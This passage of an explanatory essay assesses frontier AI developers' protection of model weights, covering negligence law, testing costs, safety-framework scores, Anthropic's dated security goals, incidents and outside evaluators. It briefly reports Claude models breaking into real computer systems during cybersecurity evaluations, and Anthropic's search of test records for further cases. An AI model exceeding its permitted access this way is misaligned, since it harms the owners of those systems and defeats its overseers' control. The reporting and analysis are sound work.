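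OpenAI takes a similar view of the problem. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its policy team calls for stronger security standards across the industry and wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for developers. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each agreed limit on a model's abilities.

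The first of these checks would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet specified the limit or how a developer would pass. A common standard for protecting weights would need its own test, preferably one that lets an outside inspector confirm a company's level of security without publishing the details. Google could then compare its security with its peers' confirmed levels, and Anthropic would have the evidence it needs to apply its matching rule.

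## Whether common practice is good enough

Even if an inspector confirmed that every frontier developer protects its weights at level 3, that would not show whether level 3 is enough. People can easily confuse the claims that a security measure is common, that it is reasonable to expect of a company, and that it will stop a particular attacker, but each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
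|---|---|---|
| The measure is common | A count of the companies that use it, preferably by someone who has seen their systems | Most published policies mention limits on access to weights |
| It is reasonable to expect | Its cost, its availability and the harm it would probably prevent | Google already replaced signing keys automatically where it could, while Microsoft did so by hand |
| It is enough | Tests that imitate the attacker, or a technical reason why the attack must fail | A security key will not sign for a fake login page |

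An SL5 facility might stop most top-priority state operations, but no company has one or could reasonably be expected to build one without government help. Staff training is common and cheap, but it won't keep out a foreign intelligence service. METR's count of common elements in safety policies is at most evidence that a measure is common, and only if companies follow their policies.

### Custom and reasonable care

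American courts have long distinguished common practice from reasonable practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted bad weather, and other tugs that received the forecasts took shelter. Neither of the two tugs had a working radio receiver.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but found that a receiver cost little and would have saved the barges. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

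Hand also thought that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, so custom still counts as evidence, though more against a company than in its favour. A developer that lacks an affordable control all its competitors have will struggle to explain why, but a court may still conclude that the whole industry was careless if nobody has the control. Google's clause on matching its peers gives custom more weight than Hand did.

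In 1947, in another barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand explained that a reasonable company takes a precaution if the burden of doing so is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm. This is much the same as the earlier comparison for security levels, except that Hand's rule always counts harm to strangers.

Courts apply negligence law to computer security too. In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a thief took $26,500 through a couple's online account, which the bank protected with only a username and password. Federal regulators had told banks in 2005 that this was not enough for risky transactions. A federal judge in Illinois let the couple's negligence claim go ahead because a jury could find that the bank had been too slow to improve its login checks. In a case about stolen weights, a court might look to RAND's lists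 or the EU Code in the same way. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn in a 2024 RAND primer on US tort law that AI developers run a significant legal risk if they don't take adequate precautions, including in how they store their models.

But a company can take reasonable care and still have its weights stolen. The tug owner had to supply a radio, not a tug that could survive any storm. Negligence law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. Victims of an attack would have to prove that a stolen model had contributed to it, and the damages might exceed everything the developer owns.

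### How much testing would show that security is enough

Suppose a company wants to show that a certain class of attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of stealing its weights in one operation. It has testers make repeated attempts, each with that attacker's full budget. If the true chance were 5 per cent, the probability that 59 independent attempts would all fail is slightly less than 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that the true chance is lower. The table multiplies RAND's upper budget for each class by 59.

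| Class of attacker | Budget for one operation | Cost of 59 simulated operations |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | $59,000 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $590,000 |
| OC3 | $1 million | $59 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $590 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $59 billion |

A frontier developer could easily pay for the tests against amateurs and lone professionals. Tests against a routine state operation would cost more than half a billion dollars, and each could last a year. Even a 5 per cent chance of success per operation might be too high, because if states ran five against the company, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 23 per cent.

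These figures make the tests look better than they are, because they are calculated as if hired testers knew everything a state's hackers know and the company's systems stayed the same throughout. AI agents may make it cheaper to imitate the weaker attackers, but they can't supply a state's secret methods or its recruits inside the company.

Testing alone therefore can't show that a company would stop a foreign intelligence agency. A technical argument is better where one exists, as it does for security keys. For other measures, the company has to make a judgement and explain it.

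### How twelve safety policies scored

Outsiders can at least judge how well companies explain their practices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of the twelve companies that had published one. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked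 the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Security measures, which the researchers call containment measures, varied more than any other part of risk treatment. The table lists seven of the twelve companies.

| Company | Overall score | Score for security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
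| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon did best on security because it gave nearly three pages of details, such as the encryption standards it uses. It had also checked some controls with formal methods, which mathematically prove that a system behaves as its designers intended. This earned Amazon 50 per cent for showing that its measures were strong enough, the highest score on that criterion. Eight companies got 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned a notable score for having outsiders verify that their security was sufficient, with 25 per cent each.

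The researchers separately scored how clearly each company had stated the security it was aiming for. G42 got 90 per cent, Google DeepMind and Meta 75, and OpenAI 10. Meta's score looks too high, since Meta names no class of attacker. G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's policy.

All these scores rate documents, so a company that wrote a detailed policy and ignored it would outscore one with excellent security and a short policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share test results. They also checked whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so Amazon's 74 per cent doesn't mean that its weights are the hardest to steal. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

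The study's most useful result is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. That score is 51 per cent, almost three times the median, so common practice is well below what some developer has already promised in writing. A court that followed Hand would find this more telling than the median, because companies can hardly call a promise impractical when a competitor has made it.

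The shortfall from 100 per cent is weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that AI companies don't yet meet. Some of the methods it calls for may not exist for AI, whereas airlines and nuclear plants had decades to develop theirs.

### Whether companies will carry out their plans

A policy's precision doesn't show whether the company will follow it, so it also matters whether the plans are credible. There are good reasons to doubt that they are. Google and Anthropic recommend no more than roughly SL4, a security level not meant to stop a state's best hackers, even for models that could automate AI research. If those hackers stole such a model as soon as it existed, its developer would lose the lead that might have given it time to make the model safe.

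SL5 might protect that lead, but preparing for it probably takes a couple of years, so a developer that waits until it has the dangerous model will be too late. Even a careful company can't easily prove to its competitors that it is keeping its commitments, so each has grounds to suspect the others of skimping on security and a reason to do the same.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic says that defending against states that use novel methods would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Google never claims to have reached SL4. Neither company is overclaiming here, but neither says when any company will be able to stop an attack by a state.

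*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 today. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, approved-software lists, and with progress towards another, egress limits. It argues that companies should start with the models they use internally, and protect any that are riskier than their best public model against at least OC4. These include unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave to study the behaviour.

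This argument is most persuasive for unreleased models that are more capable than anything on the market. It is less persuasive for versions without safeguards, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen public model. The essay also notes that companies may never test some internal versions of both kinds, so a security rule that depends on test results may never apply to them.

### Anthropic's dated security goals

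Anthropic has gone further than a general plan by setting dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and logging each change to them. It keeps the old wording on a separate page, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), so anyone can compare what it promised with what it says it did. The table covers the goals that concern theft or tampering, as they stood on 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
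|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April, with two projects |
| Work out what research would look like under extreme security, and what this would cost | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
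| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The prototype for checking answers addresses sabotage rather than theft. An attacker could secretly replace Anthropic's model with one altered to serve the attacker's purposes. If Anthropic can verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights, it can detect the switch. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic of tokens (word fragments), which has so far caught one harmless fault.

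The project on extreme security is more relevant to theft. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase to free people for more general improvements, and wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built small versions of an isolated environment, run real kinds of work in them to see how much productivity it would lose, and listed the controls it would need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. That is quick progress given its doubts in May, though Anthropic mostly left out physical security, which was part of the original goal.

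In February, Anthropic had also listed projects it did not choose, such as continuously vetting people in high-risk jobs and making all staff, including researchers, use models through an API without access to the raw weights. Both would help against the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic may be working on them outside the roadmap, but it has set no public date for either.

The goal for July 2027 matters most and is the hardest to judge. Anthropic explains it by saying that security depends on the weakest link, but a company can complete a strong majority of its improvements without strengthening its weakest link. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of the computers it now runs directly, so it is at least extending the list as its business changes.

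Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met each goal. The dates still put some pressure on the company, because a missed or postponed date appears in the log with a reason, whereas a general promise of strong security has no deadline to miss.

### What has gone wrong at AI companies

In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had made available to only a few organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group could guess the address partly because hackers had earlier stolen information about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, a start-up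 that helps train AI models.

Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web reports that the company found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights. The group reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

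The April incident shows that Anthropic had relied too much on a contractor's environment and on an address that few people knew. Keeping an address unlisted does not control who can use it. Zero trust is meant to prevent this kind of access. Anthropic applies many zero-trust checks to systems that contain weights, but the incident suggests that it did not apply them as strictly everywhere people could use its most dangerous model.

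*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two other mistakes at Anthropic, both in March 2026. A badly configured content management system, used to prepare web pages, revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Neither mistake exposed model weights or required a skilled attacker.

Other companies have had similar problems. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in, but the public did not learn of it for more than a year.

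The table lists these cases alongside the two leaks of model weights that RAND counted. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers when somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of a customer that had early access.

| Company and date | What got out | Were weights taken? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | The LLaMA model | Yes | Control over copies held by outside researchers |
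| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | No | Protection of internal messaging |
| Mistral, 2024 | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes | Control over a copy held by a customer |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Information about Mythos Preview | No | Settings of a content management system |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | No | Checks on what the company publishes |
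| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | None reported | A contractor's access |

In three of the six cases, the weak point was another organisation with legitimate access. The same is true of the security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases, and the company later added a fourth, from January 2026, involving the same outside partner. In August, Anthropic described the incidents as partly "a failure of operational security".

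No case in the table shows a foreign state defeating the main controls around a frontier model's weights. That is mildly reassuring, but the most skilled thieves would go undetected and so would not appear in the table. The cases also show that a company can protect its weights with security keys, two-party authorisation and egress limits and still make elementary mistakes elsewhere. Information exposed by such mistakes can help a later attacker, as the data from Mercor did.

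### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks mainly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

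Anthropic had also held back new models at later stages. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company paused general releases until it could improve its misuse filters, and limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

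The announcement is evidence that at least one company will sometimes slow down for security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay although no law or rule in its policy required it and no known theft had prompted it.

It is harder to tell how much safer the weights will be. Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security than it had at the time, but the passage includes no test for that standard. Training could resume in January, about six months before the target date for Anthropic's broad list of security improvements. Six weeks is enough time for a company to rotate keys, close accounts and tighten network rules, but not to rebuild a data centre.

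In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a lie about something so public. That is a fair point about a lie, but an employee would have less to expose if the company had merely delayed at a convenient moment. Someone with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle the question.

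### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check what a company has promised and whether it has changed those promises. Anthropic publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the changes marked, along with a policy for employees reporting violations. Outsiders can also see when a goal's date has passed, but not whether an egress limit covers every connection.

Anthropic withholds some of this on purpose. In its February Risk Report, it redacts an entire appendix and part of the description of two-party authorisation, citing public safety. In the roadmap, Anthropic says its redactions protect valuable intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted roadmap. Having so many readers makes it harder for managers to hide a missed goal, though most of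 those readers work for the company.

Protecting defences is a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't cover everything that companies keep to themselves. A thief gains a lot from learning which connection has no egress limit, and very little from learning how many people can request the weights. A company could draw the line roughly like this:

| Could publish at little risk | Has good reason to withhold |
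|---|---|
| The class of attacker that its weights should withstand | Known weaknesses that it has not repaired |
| How many people can request access to the weights | Who those people are |
| Whether a limit on outgoing data covers every copy of the weights | Where the copies are and how the limit works |
| How many simulated attacks succeeded last year | The methods that worked, until it has fixed the flaws |
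| Who inspected its security and what they concluded | The inspectors' detailed notes |

Outside evaluators who work within a company can check information that the company can't publish. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave researchers from METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. In its October update on independent evaluators, Anthropic says there are six of these researchers and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to Johnson, Anthropic has since also embedded evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture.

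Outside review has already proved useful, because preparing for it led Anthropic to a case it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases of Claude breaking into real systems and found three. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, which had not yet begun its review, Anthropic noticed that its search had left some out, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automatic scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further case as serious.

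Unlike a bank examiner, whose regulator can punish the bank, METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no power to punish it. METR specialises in evaluating AI models and their risks. It could confirm that Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights, or that the pretraining delay was real. But finding out whether Anthropic could stop a foreign intelligence agency would take testers with an intelligence agency's skills, and most people with those skills work for governments.
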